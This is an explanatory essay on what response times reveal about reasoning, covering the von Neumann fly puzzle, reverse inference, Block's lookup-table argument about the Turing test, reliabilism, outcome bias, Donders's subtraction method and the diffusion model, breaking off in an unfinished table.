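# Judging reasoning from outside: what a fast or slow answer shows about the thinking behind it

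## What an observer sees and what must be inferred

People often judge how somebody arrived at an answer by how long it took. A listener may take an instant reply to a hard question as a sign of brilliance or of rehearsal, but the listener observes only the question, the pause and the answer, and must infer the thinking in between. Psychologists who time volunteers in experiments face the same difficulty, as does anyone who watches an AI model produce an answer.

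### The fly between two cyclists

A story about the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) involves a judgement of this kind. *The Legend of John von Neumann* (Halmos, 1973) gives the classic version. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour. At the same moment, a fly leaves one front wheel and flies back and forth between the two front wheels at 15 miles per hour until they crush it. How far has it flown?

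The shortcut is to work out how long the fly is in the air instead of tracing its path. The cyclists close a gap of 20 miles at a combined 20 miles per hour, so they meet after one hour, and the fly covers 15 miles in that time.

The long method follows the fly's path leg by leg. On the first leg, the fly and the oncoming cyclist approach each other at 25 miles per hour and meet after 0.8 hours, when the fly has flown 12 miles. Each cyclist has ridden 8 miles, so 4 miles remain between them, a fifth of the original gap. Each leg is therefore one fifth as long as the one before, and the legs continue without end. Flying Colours Maths' *Two trains and a fly* sums them with the standard formula for a geometric series, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before: 12 + 2.4 + 0.48 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.2) = 15 miles.

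Von Neumann immediately gave the right answer to a puzzle that can be solved by a trick or, with more work, by summing a series. The disappointed questioner took his speed as a sign that he had heard the trick before, but von Neumann said he had summed the series.

This is an anecdote, and its details vary between tellings. Halmos, who had been von Neumann's assistant, did not name the questioner, and he warned that many of the stories he passed on were "undocumented and unverifiable". The physicist Eugene Wigner had told the story earlier, in a 1966 documentary film. In his version, the physicist Max Born asks the question, the fly is a swallow and the answer is fifty miles. Stewart (1998), in *The Problem That (Maybe?) Fooled John von Neumann*, has the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam ask it on a train, and cites a 1991 issue of the journal *Mathematics Teacher*. In another telling, a dinner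 hostess asks the question. Weisstein, in *Two Trains Puzzle*, writes only that von Neumann "is reputed" to have answered this way, and refers readers to Norman Macrae's 1992 biography. Quanta Magazine (2022) still used the 1973 figures.

Wigner's account carries some weight because it is the earliest and he was a friend of von Neumann's. But he was looking back some forty years, to a puzzle popular in the 1920s, and none of these accounts comes from the person who asked the question. Von Neumann also attracted legends. Halmos repeats a story that at six he could divide one eight-digit number by another in his head, and The Intrinsic Perspective lists a similar claim as false. The questioner's reasoning is worth examining whether or not the exchange took place.

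*Thinking takes time* (Richardson and Keil, 2022) spells out that reasoning. Nobody, not even von Neumann, could sum an infinite series so quickly. Remembering and guessing are both nearly instantaneous, but a guess would almost certainly be wrong, so he must have remembered the trick.

The argument is natural but weaker than it looks, partly because the series is not very hard to sum. Stewart derives the general case: if the cyclists start a distance L apart and ride at speed v, and the fly travels at speed u, the first leg is Lu/(u + v), and each later leg is q = (u − v)/(u + v) times the one before. The total is the first leg divided by 1 − q, which simplifies to Lu/2v. Somebody who sees at once that the legs shrink in a fixed ratio needs the first leg, the ratio and one division. That is a lot to do in a moment, but far less than adding up infinitely many numbers.

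A correct answer could also be a guess. The fly's speed and the answer are both 15, so a person who panicked and repeated a number from the question would have a fair chance of being right. Wigner's version has the same flaw, since its swallow flies at fifty miles per hour for fifty miles. A more careful questioner would use figures like those in daviddarling.info's *fly between trains problem*, where the trains start 200 miles apart and travel at 50 miles per hour, the fly does 75, and the answer, 150, is not in the question.

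### Response time, process and reverse inference

Response time is the interval between the end of a question and the start of the answer, and an observer can measure it with a stopwatch. The observer has to infer the process, which is the mental or computational steps that produced the answer.

Thinking can begin before the response time an observer measures. In Wigner's telling, von Neumann had the answer ready by the time Born finished describing the puzzle. His response time was close to zero, but he may have been calculating throughout Born's description. Thinking can also continue after a reply has begun. The blogger vEnhance (2015) points out in *Conversations* that a speaker who has half a second to come up with a reply can gain a little more time by opening with "uh" or "I think".

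Reasoning quality is how well a process handles its evidence, whether or not its answer is right. The shortcut and the series are both sound ways to reach 15. Repeating the fly's speed also gives 15, but it isn't sound reasoning. An observer therefore can't tell from a correct answer, or from a short pause, which process produced the answer.

Reverse inference means concluding from an observed effect, such as a short response time, that a particular cause produced it. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, criticised brain-imaging researchers' habit of seeing activity in a region and concluding that the mental function they associated with it was at work. In the fly puzzle, the argument is that he would answer fast if he knew the trick, and he did answer fast, so he knows the trick. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. It would be valid only if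 there were no other way to answer fast.

Poldrack estimated how much evidence such an inference provides in one case. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, an area of the left frontal lobe often linked with language was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). If someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that a task engaged language, seeing activity in this area should raise their estimate to 69%. That is some evidence, but not much, because too many other things activate the same area. He added that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness.

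Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) argued in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that even if intuition works fast, a fast choice need not be intuitive, because other things also make choices fast. Several researchers had relied on the speed of intuition to class quick choices as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate.

### Rival explanations

A fast answer may come from quick reasoning after the thinker hears the question, or from earlier reasoning whose result the thinker remembers or reuses. It may also be a guess.

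Halmos tells another story in which von Neumann is the observer and gets it wrong. A young scientist at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test site, had a complicated expression to evaluate. He had already worked out three cases, the last of which took him half a day with a desk calculator. When von Neumann visited, the young man asked him for advice on the formula. Von Neumann started on the cases in his head, and each time, just before he finished, the young man called out the result as if he had only then reached it. Von Neumann sulked until the young man confessed. An observer could rule out guessing from three correct answers to two decimal places, but could not tell whether the young man had worked them out quickly or beforehand.

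A scene that Halmos witnessed himself is harder to classify. During a lecture on the theory of operators, von Neumann asked whether four combinations of properties could all occur, and after two seconds said that they could. His listeners, who had been learning the subject from him for some time, needed about ten seconds. Von Neumann may have been thinking faster, as Halmos remembered it, or he may have been recalling the answer while they were checking it, since he had researched the subject for years.

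Slow answers have more possible causes. The thinker may reason slowly, or may be cautious and require more evidence before committing to an answer. They may already have an answer but need time to put it into words (a verbalisation delay). The problem may be harder than the observer supposes, or harder for this person. The thinker may also have been distracted and spent part of the pause on something else.

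Researchers have mistaken caution for a lack of ability. *On the Need to Improve the Way Individual Differences in Cognitive Function* (White and Kitchen, 2022) describes an experiment in which adults over 65 and college students decided whether strings of letters were real words. The older adults were slower, especially with uncommon words. The experimenters fitted a statistical model that uses errors as well as times, and found that the older adults processed the words as well as the students did but were more cautious and slower to press the button. The times alone would have suggested that age had damaged their ability to recognise words.

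How fast someone answers also depends on how hard the choice is, which is easy to overlook. Krajbich and colleagues had 25 volunteers choose 70 times between two ways of dividing money with another person. The volunteers took the selfish option 64% of the time, because on many trials it was by far the more attractive, and people choose quickly when one option is clearly better. Selfish choices typically took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared choices in which the preferred option was ahead by the same margin, so it is not good evidence that selfishness comes naturally and generosity takes thought. The researchers then repeated a well-known experiment on cooperation with three different prices for cooperating. Depending on the price, they could reproduce the original link between speed and generosity, remove it or reverse it. Evans,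 Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, likewise argue that conflict between the options slows people down, and find that middling decisions take longer than extreme ones.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, accept that nobody should label an answer intuitive or deliberate by its speed alone, but they object to abandoning response times altogether. Their example is a type of problem in which a stereotype conflicts with a statistic, such as when Paul sounds like a doctor but belongs to a group made up almost entirely of nurses. People mostly go with the stereotype, but they take about five seconds longer to do so than when the stereotype and statistic agree, which suggests that they notice the conflict. This defence works well for experimenters, who can change one feature of a problem and measure how response times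 change, but it helps less when an observer hears only a single answer.

### Weighing one explanation against another

An observer in that position can still ask which explanation is the most probable. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the method:

P(explanation | speed and answer) ∝ P(explanation) × P(speed and answer | explanation)

The first factor on the right is the prior probability, which is how likely the explanation was before the answer came. The second is the probability of this speed and this answer if the explanation is true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posterior probabilities, which add up to 1, the observer multiplies the two factors for each explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

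Suppose someone puts the fly puzzle to an acquaintance, who answers "15 miles" within two seconds. The probabilities here are invented, and they leave out guessing for simplicity. Before asking, the questioner would have put the probability that the acquaintance had heard the trick at 0.3, that he would discover it himself at 0.2, and that he would sum the series at 0.5. The probability of answering correctly within two seconds is 0.9 for a person who knows the trick, 0.2 for one who has to discover it, and 0.001 for an ordinary person summing the series.

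The products are 0.27, 0.04 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.3105. Dividing by that total gives about 87%, 13% and 0.2%. Summing the series was the most likely explanation at first but is now very unlikely.

If the acquaintance can instead sum series very quickly, the last probability is 0.5 rather than 0.001, and everything else stays the same.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a correct answer in two seconds | Posterior, ordinary person | Posterior, very fast at series |
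|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard the trick | 0.3 | 0.9 | 87% | 48% |
| Sees the trick afresh | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13% | 7% |
| Sums the series | 0.5 | 0.001, or 0.5 if very fast | 0.2% | 45% |

An ordinary person is 900 times as likely to answer quickly if they know the trick as they are if they sum the series. For the fast calculator the ratio is only 1.8, so the two-second answer is even weaker evidence than the brain activity in Poldrack's example. On this reading, the questioner in the story reasoned correctly about most people, but his reasoning didn't apply to the person he was questioning.

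An observer who knows only that the man is a famous mathematician has reason to credit him with fast calculation, but also to suspect that he has heard the puzzle before, since a mathematician is more likely than most people to have met a popular mathematical puzzle. If the prior for having heard the trick rises to 0.6, the other two fall to 0.1 and 0.3, and we still assume great speed at series, the posteriors become about 76%, 3% and 21%.

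If the questioner believes von Neumann's reply, the questioner now knows the process, and the two seconds become evidence of what Richardson and Keil call "a prodigious mental speed". A single pause seldom settles both a thinker's process and abilities, but an observer who already knows one can use the pause to learn about the other.

The same pause supports different conclusions depending on what the observer already believes about the thinker. Richardson and Keil, who have tested how children and adults draw such inferences, divide them into three parts: how long the response took, how long the observer expected it to take, and an explanation for the difference. Much depends on the expected time. Half a minute of silence is normal before someone answers a complicated problem, but it would be worrying if the question were the date of a spouse's birthday. A listener who hears "um" before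 the name of an object will usually expect an unfamiliar object or a rare word. If the listener knows that this speaker often forgets the names of common things, the same "um" gives no reason to expect anything unusual.

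## Does it matter how an answer was reached?

There are at least three ways to arrive at 15 miles in the fly puzzle: take the shortcut, sum the series, or repeat the fly's speed. Somebody who only wants to know how far the fly flew has no reason to care which one the answerer used. Somebody who wants to know how well the answerer reasons does have a reason, and it rests on a short argument:

1. Different processes can give the same answers.
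2. Some of those processes are better reasoning than others.
3. So answers alone do not fix reasoning quality.

The conclusion follows if "the same answers" means the same thing throughout. The phrase could mean a single answer, all the answers an observer hears, or every answer the thinker would give to any possible question. The fly puzzle proves the point for a single answer. Philosophers have mostly argued about the third and most demanding meaning, in which two systems would give the same answer to every possible question but only one would be reasoning.

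The conclusion is also fairly modest, because answers can be good evidence about the quality of the reasoning even when they don't determine it. For example, a pupil who solves forty varied problems probably isn't guessing.

### Same answers, same procedure

The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model can match a mind, which Buller sets out in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, every intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and these states occur in the same order. *Is the mind is a Turing machine?* (2012) credits the distinction to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who drew it in 1968, before Pylyshyn used it.

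Buller takes an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the same number it received, but answers 6 with 126. It might be following this rule:

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

For the numbers 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so only the final n is left. For 6, the brackets multiply to 120, and adding 6 gives 126. A second program could do the same multiplication but finish by adding 2n − n instead of n. The two programs would give the same output for every number, so they are weakly equivalent, but they take different steps, so they are not strongly equivalent. Flanagan was content to accept both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that the explanations contradict each other about the computer's intermediate states, so at most one can be true.

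If one program can compute something, so can indefinitely many others. This establishes the first premise even on its strictest reading. It gives little support to the second, because adding 2n − n is a roundabout way of adding n but hardly worse reasoning. The argument needs two processes that always give the same answer even though one is plainly worse.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block proposed such a pair in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence drawn from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. According to this definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody types. "Intelligence" here means being able to think at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

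Block asks the reader to consider every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, which is a huge but finite number. A large team of programmers picks out all the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on a tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine types the fourth sentence of a recorded conversation that begins with A, B and C. This continues until the hour is up.

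If the programmers have done their job, the machine has a sensible reply to anything. But it only matches strings, and Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Two systems could behave the same way whatever the judge typed and still differ in whether they think.

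Block argues that psychologism is not a prejudice in favour of minds built like ours. He imagines Martians who behave just as humans do, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. It would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism excludes certain kinds of processing without requiring any one kind, so it counts the Martians as intelligent but not the string-matcher.

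### Whether a clock would expose the machine

Response times can help distinguish procedures that give the same answers. Pylyshyn's example in *What is Cognitive Science?* is a calculator. It may take longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but equally long to add large numbers and small ones, and it may be unusually quick with the logarithm of 1. Explaining these timings requires describing the calculator's method, including whether it has some answers stored in advance.

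Buller describes an experiment on people that used the same idea. Saul Sternberg (1966) showed volunteers a list of one to six digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds after the last digit, he showed a test digit and asked whether it had been on the list. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. If they had gone through the list in memory and stopped at the matching digit, they would have answered faster when it came early. Sternberg inferred that people search the whole list even after they have found a match, although a search of all the digits at once can produce the same pattern if it slows down as the list grows. He could not have inferred this from the yes-or-no answers alone. *place of time in cognition* (2020) points out that many models in psychology do not use such evidence, since they predict what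 people will answer and contain no parameter for time.

Block's machine can be built so that timing doesn't give it away. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge would soon notice a machine that answered both at the same speed. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, raises this problem and solves it by storing with each reply a list of times, in milliseconds, at which its characters should appear. The machine looks up the reply, waits as long as Aunt Bertha would have waited, and types at her pace, with her pauses.

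The young man who fooled von Neumann at the Aberdeen Proving Ground used a table of three entries, and his timing made the performance convincing.

A stored delay makes each entry in the table longer but doesn't add any entries. The judge's timing is much harder to handle. McDermott imagines a judge who types "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and asks which was which. The table would then need a separate entry for every rhythm in which the judge could type each message. McDermott avoids this by assuming that the machine receives each message whole.

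Waiting can also only make a fast process look slower. If a machine takes longer to find an entry than Aunt Bertha takes to think of a reply, it can't make up the time. This isn't a problem for a table with three entries, but it is for a very large one.

### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimated how many strings of sentences could make up an hour's conversation. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of these. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

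McDermott counts more carefully and gets a larger number. A judge who may type up to 500 characters, chosen from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, has about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, most of them gibberish. If the judge must mainly use the 10,000 most common English words, the number falls to about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. Fifty exchanges then require roughly (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, or 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, entries. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is too low by his own figures, but the difference hardly matters here.) The observable universe has room for only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes with sides one Planck length long, an extremely small distance used in physics.

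The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the question round and asks how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain. He takes speech to carry 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, or about 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles nearly 17 times every second. If the store has radius r and holds αr³ bits, the longest conversation it can cover, in seconds, is

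t = log₂(αr³) / 16.7

If a store as large as the universe held one bit in every Planck-sized volume, the limit t would be about 37 seconds. A universe ten times older, with a correspondingly larger store, would add 0.6 seconds. No machine of that size could reply in time, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. When Shieber allows for this, the limit drops to about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius with a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

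Block replies that defining intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation is a claim about what the word means, and that one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could build it. He adds that physics might allow matter to be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case a lookup table of any size could fit inside a head. His first point seems right to me as far as definitions go, but few observers are trying to define intelligence. A judge who has talked to something for an hour, on subjects of the judge's choosing, wants to know whether it could be a lookup table in this universe, and by Shieber's figures it could not.

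An observer who asks only one or two questions can't rule out a small table, since anybody can memorise the answers to a dozen puzzles. Block suggests a hybrid, between this and the universe-sized table, that stores a modest number of conversations and stretches them with a "bag of tricks". McDermott doubts that this would still be a mere table. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every name the judge might have given. A program that stores the name and retrieves it later needs only one copy, but it is now keeping track of what the judge said. Each change of this kind makes the table smaller by adding some of the processing it was supposed to lack.

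### Whether the table is really mindless

McDermott's main objection is that Block has no right to assume that the table is unintelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a message, reacts based on its stored beliefs, updates them and reads the next message. A programmer could rewrite it to have a separate branch for every possible first message, with the reply worked out in advance, then do the same for every second message, and so on for the whole hour. The program would no longer need its beliefs, because the branches would already include every effect they could have had on a reply. It would now be a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and then this, type that", which is Block's table.

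Software that optimises programs routinely makes small changes like these. The replies stay the same throughout, and McDermott sees no step at which the intelligence could have disappeared. He also thinks people misjudge the table because they picture a clerk looking things up and attribute the clerk's ignorance to the whole system.

This has two problems. A series of small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step makes the difference. The more serious problem is that something has to go through the model's steps for each possible message to work out in advance what the model would type. If going through those steps is thinking, the thinking happened before the judge arrived, and the table contains its results. McDermott accepts a similar point about people. He refuses to consider a table that actors have filled by improvising every conversation beforehand, because the judge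 would really be talking to the actors after a delay. He calls his own rewriting procedure mindless, but it is hard to see why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to a thinking model's replies.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further than McDermott and argues that the table has beliefs and intelligence, whatever its origin. He holds that beliefs are whatever is mainly responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of belief. In a brain, he argues, this is the way outputs depend on inputs, however the brain is wired in between. He considers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's objection that a lookup system is static, meaning that its earlier states don't shape its later ones the way a person's earlier thoughts shape later ones. Pelczar replies that the entry in use at any moment does depend on what happened before. Readers who find it obvious that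 the table has no beliefs will probably reject his account of belief, and it isn't clear what could settle the matter.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the reason lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He thinks the example even supports a version of behaviourism, and he cites Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. But Block stipulates that the machine's side of the conversation could pass for a person's. If its linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, that behaviour must include something beyond the words in the transcript, and an observer who has only the transcript still can't tell the machine from a person.

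Block argues that the machine would be unintelligent even if its replies had not originally come from someone else. A machine that came into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent, he says, because its processing would be just as elementary. Someone who shares Ben-Yami's suspicion of inner processes need not accept this conclusion.

McDermott, Pelczar and Ben-Yami all question Block's claim to have shown, from the inner process alone, that one of two systems with identical answers is the worse thinker. None of them challenges the first premise, and McDermott's argument depends on it, since he rewrites one program into a very different one that gives the same replies.

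### What makes one process better than another

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, a theory called process reliabilism. He counted perception, memory and good reasoning as reliable processes, and wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation as unreliable ones. Because even perfect logic can lead to false conclusions from false premises, Goldman required only that reasoning tend to give true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs.

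This explains what is wrong with repeating the fly's speed, u, as the answer. The correct distance is Lu/2v, which is numerically equal to u only when the starting distance L is twice each cyclist's speed v, as it happens to be in the classic version. The guess is therefore unreliable, while the shortcut and summing the series give the right answer for any numbers, barring arithmetic mistakes.

However, every piece of thinking belongs to many types of process, some more reliable than others. The panicked guesser was repeating a number from the question, which is usually a bad method, but he was also repeating the fly's speed in a puzzle where L equals 2v, which never fails. Goldman noticed this difficulty himself. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that reliabilists had no principled way to say which type counts. A sensible reply in this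 case is that the guesser didn't know or care whether L equalled 2v, so the condition shouldn't be part of the description of his method. That seems right, but it relies on facts about what guided him, and such facts are not always so easy to establish.

Reliabilism also gives Block only limited help. Two processes that give the same answer to every question are right equally often, so if Block's machine and Aunt Bertha agree on everything, reliability can't rank one above the other unless we class them under broader types of process. Looking up an answer in a correct table is about as reliable as a process can be. A reliabilist can accept the argument from identical answers when two processes have agreed on the questions asked so far and would disagree on others, but needs another standard to distinguish processes that never disagree.

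A thought experiment from Laurence BonJour (1980) gives some reason to want a further standard. A man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. Many philosophers agree with BonJour that this belief is irrational from Norman's point of view, however reliable its source. If the quality of reasoning depends on how well a process handles its evidence, Norman does badly because he has no evidence to handle. A machine that only matches strings would do badly for the same reason.

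### Good decisions with bad results

People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

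Across the studies, participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected theirs. When the decisions were gambles, participants also rated a choice more highly if the rejected option turned out badly.

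These studies suggest that people, on reflection, think process and outcome are separate things to judge, though they don't prove that people are right. The studies also depend on participants knowing what the decision-maker knew. In ordinary life observers often don't know this, and then a bad result can be legitimate evidence of bad thinking, although a single result is weak evidence compared with a long run. In an invented example, careful surgeons lose 8% of their patients in an operation and careless ones lose 16%, and a given surgeon is equally likely to be either. After one death, the probability that the surgeon is careless rises from 50% to 67%. After one success, it falls only to 48%. But if 16 of the surgeon's next 100 patients die, the evidence favours carelessness by about 31 to 1.

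### Judging by results alone

A stronger view is that only results over many cases matter. People trust a thermometer without asking how it works, as long as it has been right often enough. This view avoids outcome bias because it gives little weight to any single result. It is close to reliabilism, which judges a process by how often it is right, except that it considers the answerer's record instead of the process behind the particular answer. An observer may not need to know about either the record or the process when the answer itself is easy to check, as with a claimed solution to an equation.

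The two approaches disagree about lucky guesses. A reliabilist can call guessing a poor way to reach an answer even when the guess is correct. The guesser's record doesn't show this until they have answered enough questions to start getting some wrong, and even then it can mislead an observer who selects the best performers afterwards. Someone who guesses at ten true-or-false questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If a thousand people guess, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will get a perfect score and look like an expert.

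Asking more questions of the same kind won't reveal that answers are copied. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. However many pairs of games he plays, he scores exactly 50%, which makes him the grandmasters' equal on results alone. Relaying moves is a reliable way to find good ones, so a reliabilist may not object to the moves. But it would be a mistake to credit Jones with the reasoning, which the grandmasters did. His method would fail if he had to play only one of them.

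Knowledge of the process is most useful for new problems. An observer who had only seen Flanagan's computer answer the numbers 1 to 5, all correctly, would naturally expect it to answer 6 with 6, while somebody who had read the program would expect 126. A defender of judging by results can accept this and say that the process matters only because it helps to predict results that nobody has seen yet. This is a good reply, and it leaves a real disagreement only over systems like Block's machine and Aunt Bertha, whose answers would never differ. Most observers can learn more about the process by asking another question. In the fly puzzle, changing the numbers is enough to catch somebody who only repeated the fly's speed.

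## What a response time is made of

Psychologists also learn from response times by changing the task and comparing how long people take. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on several versions of a simple task, each of which seemed to need one more mental step than the last. He took the difference in time between one version and the next to be how long the added step took.

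### Donders's subtractions

The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes three kinds of task. In the simplest, a light comes on and the person presses a button. In a go/no-go task, either of two lights may come on, and the person presses the button for one and does nothing for the other. In a choice task, each light has its own button. Every response involves seeing a light and moving a finger. The go/no-go task adds telling the lights apart, and the choice task adds selecting a button as well. Donders could therefore subtract:

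time to tell the lights apart = go/no-go time − simple time

time to select a button = choice time − go/no-go time

If the three tasks took 0.20, 0.25 and 0.29 seconds (invented figures), telling the lights apart would take 0.05 seconds and selecting a button 0.04.

Donders also timed spoken replies. One person spoke a syllable into a recording device, and another repeated it as quickly as possible. A tuning fork vibrating 261 times a second left a trace beside the traces of their voices. Donders counted the vibrations between the start of one sound and the start of the other, which gave the reply time to within about four thousandths of a second.

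*Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a chapter for students, explains the logic with a sprinter who passes the 90-metre mark after 9.2 seconds and finishes 100 metres in 10. Subtracting gives 0.8 seconds for the last ten metres, and a slow start doesn't distort this result because both times include the same first 90 metres. Donders similarly had to assume that a person who also has to choose between buttons still sees the light, tells it from the other and moves a finger exactly as fast as before. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion. If having two buttons makes people press more hesitantly, the subtraction will include that hesitation in the time spent choosing.

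The chapter reports that in some studies people were faster on the choice task than on the go/no-go task, so Donders's subtraction gives a negative time for selecting a button. The chapter attributes this to practice, because people become expert at almost any task they repeat, and an expert's time on one task is not comparable with a novice's time on another.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, explains how to test pure insertion with four tasks. The first has neither of two extra steps, the second has one, the third has the other and the fourth has both. If insertion is pure, each step must add the same time whether or not the other is present. Sternberg notes that people who use the subtraction method often skip such tests. *An ERP study of cognitive architecture and the insertion of mental processes* (2011) instead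 looked for the extra step in electrical recordings of brain activity. A signal over the supplementary motor areas, which help to prepare movements, appeared in a choice task but not in a go/no-go task. Choosing therefore seems to add something, but pure insertion also requires everything else to stay the same.

Sternberg prefers to keep the task the same and vary two of its features. If each feature affects a different stage, and the stages follow one another, the two effects on the average response time should add up. Research on lost sleep shows why this method matters. Sleepy people do worse on so many tasks that some researchers concluded sleepiness impairs all thinking. But when others varied features within one task, lack of sleep appeared to slow people's recognition of what they saw and not their selection of a response. Sternberg suggests that every task researchers can measure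 may include some perception, so sleepy people would do worse on all of them even if only their perception suffered.

These methods compare average times and leave out mistakes. But people can answer faster by accepting more errors, or slower by trying to avoid them. This is called the speed–accuracy trade-off. A person can save time by not bothering to check, even when the task involves the same stages. Psychologists therefore needed a model that predicts times and errors together.

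### How the diffusion model works

The diffusion model is the best-known model of this kind. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed it in the 1970s to explain how people retrieve memories, and *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reviews later work on it. The model describes a choice between two answers. In a typical task, a viewer watches a cloud of dots on a screen, most moving at random and a few moving steadily left or right, and has to say which way those few are going.

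The model represents the viewer's evidence as a point on a line. The wrong answer lies at 0 and the right answer at a higher value, a. The point starts between them, at z, and moves up and down as evidence comes in. When it reaches either end, the viewer commits to that answer.

The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the point moves towards the right answer. It is higher for easier questions and for people who take in the evidence better. Random noise also moves the point. With a drift rate of 2 and the noise set to 1, the drift moves the point an average of 0.02 towards the right answer in a hundredth of a second, while the noise typically moves it 0.1 either way. A single moment's evidence is therefore almost useless, but over a full second the drift adds up to 2 and the noise typically to only about 1, because random movements partly cancel out.

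The distance between the two ends, a, measures caution. A cautious person sets the ends far apart, so the decision takes longer but noise is less likely to carry the point to the wrong end. The starting point, z, represents an initial lean. Someone with no lean starts halfway, at a/2. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the question and pressing the button.

None of these quantities has a natural unit. If the drift rate, the distances and the noise all doubled, the times and errors would stay the same, so researchers have to fix one of the values. The examples here set the noise to 1. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* uses the common convention of 0.1, which makes v, a and z ten times smaller without changing any prediction.

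The probability P of reaching the right answer is

P = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

and the mean decision time is

(aP − z) / v

The second formula divides the average net distance the point travels by its speed to get the time. The point finishes at a with probability P and otherwise at 0, so its average finishing position is aP. Subtracting the starting position gives the average net distance.

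For someone who starts halfway, the formulas simplify to

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(av/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as av/2 grows. Without noise, the point would take a/2v to cover the distance a/2 at speed v. The tanh term makes the average shorter than this, because noise sometimes carries the point to the wrong end.

A thinker with v = 2, a = 1.6 and 0.30 seconds of non-decision time has an av of 3.2, so P is 1/(1 + 0.041), or 96%. The mean decision time is 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.37 seconds. Adding the 0.30 seconds of non-decision time gives a mean response time of 0.67 seconds.

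### The same pause from different causes

A rise in mean response time to 0.80 seconds could come entirely from a lower drift rate, greater caution or a longer delay in producing the answer. The table gives figures for each case, and for a thinker with a low drift rate and a head start.

| Thinker | Drift rate v | Boundary separation a | Start z | Non-decision time | Mean response time | Correct |
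|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
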